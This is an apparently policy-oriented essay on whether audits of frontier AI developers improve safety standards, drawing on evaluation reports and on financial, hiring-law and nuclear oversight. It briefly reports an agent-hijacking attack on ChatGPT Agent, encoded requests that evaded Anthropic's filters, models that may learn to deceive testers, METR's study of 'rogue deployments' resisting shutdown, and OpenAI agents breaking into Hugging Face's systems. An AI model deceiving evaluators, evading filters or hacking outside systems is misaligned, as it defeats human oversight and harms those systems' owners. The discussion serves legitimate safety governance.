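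Incident reports can reveal harms that a standard leaves out. Brundage and colleagues compared their four categories of risk with 300 recent entries in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of AI failures. The categories covered every entry except those that did not involve frontier AI or had not caused significant harm. This is a sensible check, but it can find only omissions that have already led to an incident. Manheim and colleagues warn that waiting for proof of a kind of abuse before testing for it makes risk assessment reactive and ineffective. For the worst harms, people who set standards will have to rely on tests, near misses and expert argument, and will sometimes impose rules that later prove too strict.

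### What learning requires

The auditor in the example could compare three answers to the same problem because it had three clients. Apollo Research's *Theories of Change for AI Auditing* argues that competition and antitrust concerns probably confine a developer's internal auditors to its own systems, while an outside auditor can gain experience with several developers' models. Apollo audits AI systems, so it benefits from this argument, but outside auditors do have this advantage. Brundage and colleagues add that lessons from the most advanced systems could help less capable developers prepare for the same risks.

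Developers may fear that a shared auditor will leak their secrets to competitors. The auditor could describe patterns without naming companies, but readers could often guess which companies it meant because there are only about half a dozen frontier developers.

Other companies also have to hear about the findings. Manheim and colleagues complain that developers quietly train failures out of their models, so competitors learn about neither the failure nor the fix. They want auditors to report failures even if the company corrects them before release. Brundage and colleagues see value in letting companies fix problems privately first, provided the findings eventually become public. That delay makes sense for a security flaw that attackers could exploit, but it is harder to justify for a vaguely worded promise.

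Reports also have to be comparable, and at present many are not. In *Audit Cards*, Staufer, Reuel and colleagues (2025) propose a standard format covering who the auditors are, what they examined and how, what access and resources they had, how the company selected and paid them, and who reviewed their work. They scored 20 evaluation reports on frontier systems from 0 to 2 for how fully each provided this kind of information, and the average was 0.86. The reports averaged 1.25 on what the evaluators examined, but only 0.35 on access and 0.15 on selection and payment.

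These scores measure the reporting, not the quality of the evaluations, and many of the reports came from developers. The missing details still matter because, if one company's model looks safer than another's, readers need to know whether that model's evaluators had less access.

Several groups are working on standards for auditing and evaluating AI. Brundage and colleagues want each audit report to state its scope, exclusions, level of assurance, conclusions, reasoning and recommendations. They also want watchdogs to check whether assessments meet AEF-1, an early standard under which evaluators disclose matters such as conflicts of interest. The Canadian AI Safety Institute's *What information should AI evaluators share?* recommends reporting the exact system tested and the uncertainty in the results, but withholding details that would enable misuse or spoil the test. The *NAAIMES Best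 Practice Document* (2026) comes from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of ten members, including the United States and the European Union, that wants internationally recognised ways to evaluate advanced AI.

Participants in a discussion described by the UK AI Security Institute did not settle how flexible a report template should be. A fixed template makes companies easier to compare, but it may have no place for a problem its designers did not foresee.

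Somebody then has to be able to change the standard. Manheim and colleagues want a permanent board to do this for AI auditing. They argue that one-off standards are harmful because they multiply, contradict each other and go out of date, with nobody responsible for replacing them. They point out that the Financial Accounting Standards Board routinely gives guidance on new accounting questions, and that the US workplace safety regulator writes letters explaining how its rules apply to new cases. An AI board could likewise decide quickly whether "noted" counts as an answer, without rewriting the whole standard.

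*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) proposes something similar within a single lab. A review board would watch for auditors applying different standards, and the lab's leaders would receive regular reports recommending changes to how the lab does research. This could improve that lab's practices quickly, but other labs would benefit only if it shared the reports.

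The standard also has to change about as fast as the technology. With annual audits, the two rounds in the example would take two years. Brundage and colleagues propose reviewing slow-changing matters such as governance once or twice a year, adding reviews after events such as releases and serious incidents, and monitoring live systems automatically. A standards body could likewise revise some requirements more often than others. Rules about who approves a release might last for years, while rules about which tests to run might need changing every few months.

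### A body to oversee the auditors

Brundage and colleagues want policymakers to create an "auditor of auditors", modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board. The new body would be a nonprofit that sets standards for auditors, inspects their work, and fines them or withdraws their accreditation for serious violations. The government would have final approval of its standards, but the body could pay staff more than a government agency can and, its supporters hope, act faster.

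To make it harder for any one group to control the body, a significant share of its board would come from outside both the AI and auditing industries. Several governments could have the power to appoint and remove board members. *Outsider Oversight* (2022) argued earlier for such a board. The board could also decide whether companies must change auditors periodically and whether auditors may sell other services to the companies they audit.

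The body could help improve standards by checking whether auditors agree. Brundage and colleagues suggest measuring how often auditors reach similar conclusions from the same evidence, and having a second auditor repeat an audit with the same access. If one auditor passed Company A's nine answers of "noted" and another failed them, the body would know that the rule was unclear before many companies took advantage of it. But auditors with the same training and methods could agree and still be wrong, so agreement would not prove that a standard was strict enough.

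Brundage and colleagues also want the goals of audits to stay the same while the methods change. In the example, the goal might be that independent experts have a realistic chance to find serious problems before release, and that the company deals with what they find. The 30-day minimum and the number of experts would be methods, which the body could revise as evidence came in. An auditor could then fail Company A for undermining the goal even if it had followed every instruction. Companies would dispute some of these judgements, and Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that too much flexibility could encourage companies to look for a lenient auditor.

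Under this plan, an oversight board for AI would only supervise auditors, like its model in American finance, so somebody else would have to write the requirements for developers. Otherwise the board could make audits of weak frameworks more consistent without strengthening the frameworks. Manheim and colleagues propose a board that would define tests for models, but they too leave regulators and lawmakers to decide which practices to require. The standards authority planned by Google, OpenAI and Anthropic could write the requirements, but the companies would then help decide which criticisms of themselves became rules.

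Whoever revises the requirements should also check whether they work. A report from NIST, the US standards agency, outlines a possible way to evaluate whether an AI standard meets goals such as minimising harm. In the example, a board could check whether fewer serious problems were found after release once companies had adopted the 30-day rule, while allowing for changes in the models.

### How experience could make standards worse

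According to Goodhart's law, when a measure becomes a target, people pursue it at the expense of what it was supposed to track. Company A answered all nine concerns because the auditor would count the answers. Numerical limits can have a similar effect. Manheim and colleagues argue that if complying with a limit costs money, companies have a reason to get as close to it as they can.

Tests of models are vulnerable too, because developers can train their models to pass. Apollo Research warns that even without such training, the models that survive repeated testing may be those best at deceiving testers. Keeping tests secret helps, but auditors should use them sparingly, because developers who repeatedly discard models that fail will end up selecting for models that pass.

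Auditors may also come to treat common practice as good practice. If all three companies in the example had given their experts five days, the auditor might never have considered 30 days. A legal minimum can have the same effect. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (2024) argues that New York City's law on bias audits gives auditors a reason to meet only the minimum independence requirements, even if those are too weak. Standard writers can counter this by borrowing from other industries, as SaferAI did for its scoring criteria. They can also look at results. If experts given five days miss most of the serious problems that users later find, five days is too short.

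Auditors who fear losing clients could especially hinder this kind of learning. An auditor can leave out that a promise is too vague without saying anything false, and then nobody who could fix the problem hears about it. Brundage and colleagues note that other professions typically regard a client as a threat to an auditor's independence when it provides 10% or 15% of the auditor's fees. An auditor that worked only for six frontier developers and charged them equal fees would get about 17% of its fees from each. Taking on other kinds of clients would lower that share, but each developer would still be a valuable customer.

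Apollo Research thinks regulators should choose the auditors, although it might lose business as a result. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* suggests that the Frontier Model Forum help start a common fund. The Forum represents the industry, so someone independent would still have to select the auditors.

Early standards can become hard to change because companies that have built procedures around them tend to resist revisions. A permanent board could review every requirement by a fixed date and publish its evidence for keeping or changing each one. The old requirement should stay in force until the board agrees on a replacement. If it expired first, a company that disliked it could get rid of it by delaying the agreement.

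## What audit experience has changed so far

Outside evaluators have reported problems in frontier AI systems since 2023, so there is now some evidence of how developers respond. A report may lead a developer to fix one product or to change its own practices so that later products avoid the same problem, or it may lead to a change in a standard that several companies follow. Only the last of these directly supports the defenders' claim that audits will show how to write better rules. The first two are useful, but a competitor can go on making the same mistake.

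### Problems that developers fixed

The clearest fixes followed tests by two government bodies, Britain's AI Security Institute and CAISI in the United States. In 2025, CAISI tested ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that could browse the web and carry out tasks for users. OpenAI reported in September that CAISI had found two security flaws. The company's engineers at first thought the flaws were useless to an attacker because other protections would block the attack. CAISI then combined the flaws with a technique for hijacking AI agents, and the attack worked about half the time. It could have let a skilled attacker control the agent's computer and impersonate the user on other websites. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day.

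Anthropic reported in the same month that government testers had found a way to encode harmful requests so that its filters missed them. The company said it had redesigned its safeguards to counter that whole class of attack instead of blocking only that one method. Later models could also benefit from the new design.

A smaller case had both effects. Anthropic says on its Transparency Hub, a web page about its safety practices, that it used advice from Thorn, a child protection nonprofit, about the signs of online grooming to update its filters and its rules for users. It says it also added those signs to its tests of future models.

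The companies chose which of these successes to describe, and neither government body could have forced them to act. The AI Security Institute tests models mainly to inform governments, according to its *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*. Other developers could read about the ChatGPT Agent flaws, but no shared standard required them to check their own agents for similar flaws.

### How often companies respond

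Stephen Casper and three colleagues tried to measure how often findings lead to action in *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, which the Belfer Center published in November 2026. They collected 449 reports published between March 2023 and August 2026 by government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations. The reports contained 1,120 findings, and the team selected those that revealed a possible safety hazard in an identifiable model or company, using developers' own safety frameworks to decide what counted as a hazard.

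| Group of findings | Number |
|---|---|
| All findings about frontier models | 1,120 |
| Possible safety hazards in an identifiable model or company | 211 |
| Hazards that policymakers took up in some documented way | 40 |
| Hazards that led to binding action | 1 |
| Hazards that met the study's criteria for significant risk | 179 |
| Significant risks with a specific, proportionate and public response from the company | 25 |

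A response counted only if the company publicly described a particular measure, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a limit on access, and explicitly linked it to the finding. The researchers found no such response to 154 of the 179 significant risks (86%).

Companies may have quietly addressed some of those 154 risks, perhaps to avoid drawing attackers' attention to a weakness. If they addressed half of them, the total addressed would be 102 of the 179 risks, or 57%. Public evidence cannot show whether the true figure is nearer to 14% or to 100%.

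The low figure is more worrying for shared learning than for safety at any one company. Competitors cannot copy a fix they have not heard about, and standards bodies cannot turn it into a rule. Some lessons may be shared privately, which the Belfer study would not detect. According to Anthropic's Transparency Hub, the Frontier Model Forum announced plans in 2026 to share information beyond its members.

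The figures for policymakers, which come closest to measuring changes in shared rules, are also low. Policymakers took up about a fifth of the hazards, and only one case involved binding action. But most of the reports probably concern tests of models, so the study provides little evidence about what full audits of a company's safety practices might achieve. It also covers only outside work, while developers do most of their testing themselves. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* traced 519 evaluations cited in 75 of the public reports that accompany new models and found that 68% were internal.

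Casper and colleagues compared AI evaluators with the bodies that oversee food, drugs, energy, transport and finance. They concluded that formal procedures for responding to findings and checking fixes would make companies more consistent. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) proposes such a procedure. A company would document what it had changed and why, and the verifier would retest the system, including for new problems caused by the fix. The body that licenses verifiers would receive the full record and could notice when several companies had the same fault. No public record of fixes currently makes that easy.

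### What has changed between companies and evaluators

So far, experience has changed the terms on which evaluators work more visibly than it has changed the safety rules for developers. The best example is METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a pilot in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models and their unedited reasoning, along with non-public information about how it used and monitored AI. METR examined whether AI agents inside the companies could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without people's knowledge or permission. It concluded that they plausibly could start a small one but could not make it highly resistant to shutdown.

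Some of METR's earlier contracts required it to submit reports for a company's approval. METR won better terms for the pilot, in which none of the four companies could veto the public report, but those terms applied only to that exercise.

Other terms of the pilot limited what anyone could learn from it. A company could leave without public notice at any point before it approved the use of its non-public information, so readers cannot know whether a fifth company joined and withdrew. Companies could also remove or anonymise non-public details, and METR mentioned this only if it thought the missing details were highly relevant to its conclusions.

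METR was unusually frank about how depending on companies' goodwill affected its report. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant to its main assessment, and it tried not to invite prominent comparisons between the companies. METR may have compared them privately, but readers can't learn from the report which company's monitoring worked best.

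METR concluded from the pilot that future assessments need clearer standards for what companies must disclose to assessors and the public. This finding is useful, but nobody has yet turned it into a requirement for all four companies. METR tentatively planned to repeat the exercise in late 2026.

Developers have also drawn lessons from being evaluated. OpenAI notes in *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) that many early evaluations treated models like chatbots and simply asked them questions. It recommends better ways to design tests and hopes these lessons will inform new standards. The Frontier Model Forum published a similar document in 2025, pooling its members' methods. Both documents give advice on testing that developers are not required to follow.

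On 16 November 2026, OpenAI signed agreements with four independent assessors, including METR and Apollo Research, to work inside the company. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of assessors but argued that the arrangement fell short of Sam Altman's September pledge to give evaluators the same access as employees. Competition may have helped, since Altman made his pledge in response to Anthropic's. Developers can copy good practice from each other without an auditor's recommendation, but they may copy only part of it.

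### The missing compliance reviews

Anthropic and G42 both promised to commission compliance reviews of their safety frameworks every year or so, but neither seems to have published one. A completed review followed by a better version of the framework would be the most direct evidence that audit experience improves the standards.

Anthropic's Transparency Hub, last updated in July 2026, lists several other kinds of outside scrutiny. Government institutes and METR have tested Anthropic's models, independent assessors have examined its cybersecurity, and the company is certified under ISO 42001, an international standard for managing AI within an organisation. The page mentions no completed outside review of whether Anthropic followed its *Responsible Scaling Policy*. Anthropic had made its promise of such a review by May 2025 at the latest, so the first would have been due by about the middle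 of 2026.

Anthropic may have commissioned a review without publishing it. Such a review could help its staff and directors, but other companies could learn nothing from it. The public record contains only the compliance check Anthropic carried out on itself in 2024.

There is no public case yet of a compliance review improving a safety framework. The closest examples are METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports, which assess the company's reasoning about risk rather than its compliance. These reviews have led to changes in individual documents. During the first, in 2025, METR asked for more evidence after reading Anthropic's drafts, and both the report and the review went through several revisions. This is good evidence that outside criticism can improve one company's work.

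### The dispute over publication

Developers may also keep findings from anyone who could use them to improve a standard. In September 2026, Dario Amodei of Anthropic said evaluators should be free to publish their key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI promised "editorial independence" a few days later. But in October, Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* (2026) reported that both companies had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish. Its two sources, both familiar with the talks, said the companies feared that evaluators working on their premises might take secrets to competitors.

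Stan (2026), in *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says*, reports that Anthropic and OpenAI both wanted strict control until at least 5 October, according to two sources, and that by 8 October Anthropic's talks with some evaluators had moved on. Anthropic replied that evaluators it already knows choose their own methods and decide what to publish, but that it reserves the right to review and approve reports from new evaluators until they know its models better. OpenAI denied that it was seeking approval over entire reports. It usually removes confidential details, and evaluators may disclose that it has made large cuts.

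On 15 October, two days after the Reuters story, Anthropic announced that METR would publish the results of its risk assessments.

Each of these terms would affect shared learning differently. Anthropic's right of approval applies to new evaluators, which the field needs to grow beyond a handful of organisations. A new firm with an unwelcome finding would have less reputation to protect it than an established firm, and perhaps more to lose from a dispute.

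OpenAI's right to remove confidential details is narrower, but a person familiar with past dealings told Reuters that companies' most valuable secrets can overlap with the information needed to judge a model's risk. This overlap affected METR's November assessment of Anthropic, from which the company removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Readers learned METR's conclusion but little about how to reach a similar one at another company.

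The companies had also discussed having their own staff observe evaluators at work, and barring evaluators embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. Observers could make employees less willing to talk. The ban would protect trade secrets, but it would also prevent the people with the best access from comparing developers. An organisation could send a different team to each company, but the ban would then achieve little unless the teams kept their findings from each other.

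A report can remain useful even when the company it covers has influenced the text. In August 2026, METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, published an investigation of how OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face's systems. According to Radar Digital's *OpenAI and Anthropic sought control over AI audits* (2026), the investigators spent six days at OpenAI and had access to more than a thousand logs of the agents' actions. They changed the report's structure, emphasis and tone after comments from OpenAI, which could also remove non-public information. But they said they had marked every omission relevant to their conclusions.

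*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) recommends that evaluators publish detailed reports at least quarterly and be guaranteed that developers cannot block their findings. It acknowledges that companies are more willing to take part when they have a right to withdraw, as in METR's pilot. Guaranteed publication might therefore lead to fewer but more informative assessments, unless a law or a large customer required developers to accept it.

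The Hugging Face break-in probably did more to change behaviour across the industry than any routine evaluation has. It prompted Anthropic to search its own records for similar break-ins. It also led to a new, voluntary expectation, set out in the White House accord, that all six signatories would prevent their models from hacking.

### Financial auditing after Enron

Financial auditing has a much longer history, and its best-known reform also began with a disaster. Before 2002, American accountants largely supervised themselves. Their professional body issued the auditing standards, and the big firms reviewed each other's work. Around the time the energy company Enron collapsed in late 2001, Deloitte gave a clean review to Enron's auditor, Arthur Andersen.

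Some of the accounting rules were weak too. One let a company leave the debts of certain kinds of separate entity out of its accounts if outside investors supplied capital worth at least 3% of the entity's assets. Enron used such entities to hide how much it owed, and at least one of them failed even the 3% test. Since 1982, the Financial Accounting Standards Board had been reconsidering when companies must include other entities in their accounts, but it didn't replace the 3% rule until January 2003, about a year after Enron went bankrupt. By then auditors had applied the rule for more than a decade, so experience alone had not been enough to fix it.

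Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) in July 2002, after a second huge accounting fraud, at the telecommunications company WorldCom. The PCAOB took over setting auditing standards for listed companies, subject to approval by the Securities and Exchange Commission. It also inspects the audit firms, the largest every year. A compulsory fee on listed companies and brokers pays for most of its work, so a company cannot stop paying because it dislikes the result. AI evaluation has nothing like this yet. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic pays Accenture to evaluate it, although Anthropic says pooled or government funding would be better.

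Several studies suggest that the change improved audits:

- DeFond and Lennox (2011), in *The effect of SOX on small auditor exits and audit quality*, found that more than 600 small audit firms left the market after the reform. They were of lower quality on average than the firms that stayed, and their former clients got stricter auditors.
- Lamoreaux (2016), in *Does PCAOB inspection access improve audit quality?*, used the fact that some foreign governments did not let the PCAOB inspect auditors in their countries. Auditors whom it could inspect issued more warnings that a client might fail and reported more weaknesses in clients' financial controls.
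- Gipper, Leuz and Maffett (2020), in *Public Oversight and Reporting Credibility*, found that share prices responded more strongly to companies' earnings news once inspections began, which suggests that investors trusted the figures more.

Lamoreaux's comparison helps separate the effect of inspection from the other changes Congress made in 2002. The auditors compared all had clients on the same American stock exchanges, but the PCAOB could inspect only some of them, so the difference between the two groups is more likely to come from inspection. Even so, inspection has not made poor audits rare. The PCAOB found serious deficiencies in 46% of the audits it examined in 2023 and 39% in 2024, though it chooses many of the riskier ones.

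Routine inspection has also improved a shared standard. In 2004, the PCAOB issued detailed rules for auditing companies' financial controls. Its inspectors found that many auditors were spending too much time on minor controls, and companies complained about the cost. In 2007, the board replaced the rules with a shorter standard that directed auditors to the biggest risks. Defenders of AI auditing hope for something similar. The revision took three years and depended on a body that could both see many firms' work and change the standard.

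The parallel with AI is strongest in how auditors are supervised. AI evaluators, like accountants before 2002, largely set their own rules and depend on the companies they examine, so some researchers want a similar oversight board. The parallel is much weaker for the criteria auditors apply. Accountants already had thousands of pages of rules for measuring profit and debt, and inspectors could compare thousands of audits with later bankruptcies and corrected accounts. An AI board would supervise the audits of perhaps six leading developers, with no agreed measure of acceptable risk and, if things go well, no catastrophes to compare with the auditors' conclusions.

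### New York City's law on hiring software

New York City's experience shows that people can learn very little from audits required by law. Since July 2023, employers in the city that use certain automated tools to choose between candidates have had to commission an independent bias audit every year and publish a summary. The auditor compares how often the tool selects people of different sexes and racial or ethnic groups. The law sets no limit on the difference between these rates, so a tool cannot fail the audit.

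For *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster, Vecchione and colleagues, 2024), 155 students searched the websites of 391 employers for these audits. They found 18 audit reports and 13 of the notices that employers must give to candidates. The researchers could not tell how many of the other employers were breaking the law, because it covers only tools that replace or substantially assist human decisions, and employers judge for themselves whether a tool does so. xAI made a similar argument about scope when it said that its limit on dishonesty did not apply to a coding model.

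For *Auditing Work* (2024), Groves, Metcalf and colleagues interviewed 16 experts and practitioners to find out why the law was working so badly. Lobbying had narrowed the law's definition of covered tools so far that most companies considered theirs exempt. The law was also unclear about who counted as an independent auditor, and auditors struggled to get data from employers and software vendors.

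Enforcement was also weak. The New York State Comptroller reported in December 2025 that city officials had checked 32 companies and identified one case of noncompliance. The comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 possible cases. The city agency responsible had received only two complaints in two years.

The City Council can change the law, and the agency can change the detailed rules, but neither had tightened the audit itself in its first two years. No scandal had forced them to, and with so few published audits they had little evidence about what a better test would measure. Outside researchers and the comptroller learned far more about the law's faults than the routine audits revealed.

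Like the new rules for frontier AI, the law gives the company a lot of control over what the auditor examines. In Illinois, a developer writes the framework its auditor uses, and under the White House accord it decides what its controls are for. But AI regulators have an easier task in one respect, because they know who the leading developers are. A regulator can ask six companies for their audits, while New York City has tens of thousands of employers and no list of those that use hiring software. The bias audit is also much simpler than an audit of catastrophic risk. Its formula is public and anyone with the data can repeat it, so technical difficulty does not explain the poor results.

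### Peer inspection in nuclear power

American nuclear power offers the most encouraging example, though it too began with an accident. In September 1977, a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio. The operators misread what was happening but recovered in time. An engineer at the company that designed the reactor warned colleagues that the same mistake could be much more serious elsewhere, but nobody sent clear instructions to other plants. In March 1979, a similar valve stuck open at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. The operators made a similar mistake, and about half of the reactor core melted.

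The industry set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) before the end of that year. INPO writes standards of good practice that go beyond the legal minimum set by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. About every two years, it sends each plant a team that includes experienced staff from other plants. The team watches people work, compares what it sees with INPO's standards and gives its findings to the plant's managers. INPO also studies unusual events across the industry, such as a stuck valve at one plant, and can change the standard for every plant without waiting for another accident. It tells the plants what to change and checks on later visits whether they have done so.

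In 1980, a typical American reactor had about seven unplanned automatic shutdowns a year, and by the 2000s it had none in most years. INPO deserves only part of the credit, because the government also tightened its rules after Three Mile Island and owners had strong financial reasons to keep their plants running. But every plant records these near misses in the same way, so the industry could see that it was improving without waiting decades to count meltdowns.

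Peer inspection also needed outside pressure. *Hostages of Each Other* (Rees, 1994) describes how managers at the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania resisted INPO's criticism for years. They faced serious consequences only after the government learned that control room operators had been sleeping on duty and shut the plant in 1987. INPO then took its complaints to the company's board, and the top executives soon left. Inspectors could miss physical dangers too. In 2002, after years of visits by both INPO and the government, workers at Davis-Besse discovered that acid had eaten through the thick steel of the reactor's lid, leaving only the thin stainless steel lining to hold in the pressure.

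Frontier AI developers share one of the conditions that made INPO possible. There are few of them, and a disaster at any one could bring public anger and strict regulation on the rest. Anthropic's search of its records after the Hugging Face break-in suggests they know this.

The AI industry also lacks other conditions that helped INPO. Most electricity companies in 1979 were regional monopolies, so a plant in Ohio lost nothing by helping one in Pennsylvania. Reactors stay in service for decades, which gives inspectors time to learn what good operation looks like, whereas an AI model may be out of date within months. INPO also depends on sending experienced people from one company to inspect another. If OpenAI and Anthropic stop embedded evaluators from working for two developers at once, they will rule out even a weaker version of that method.
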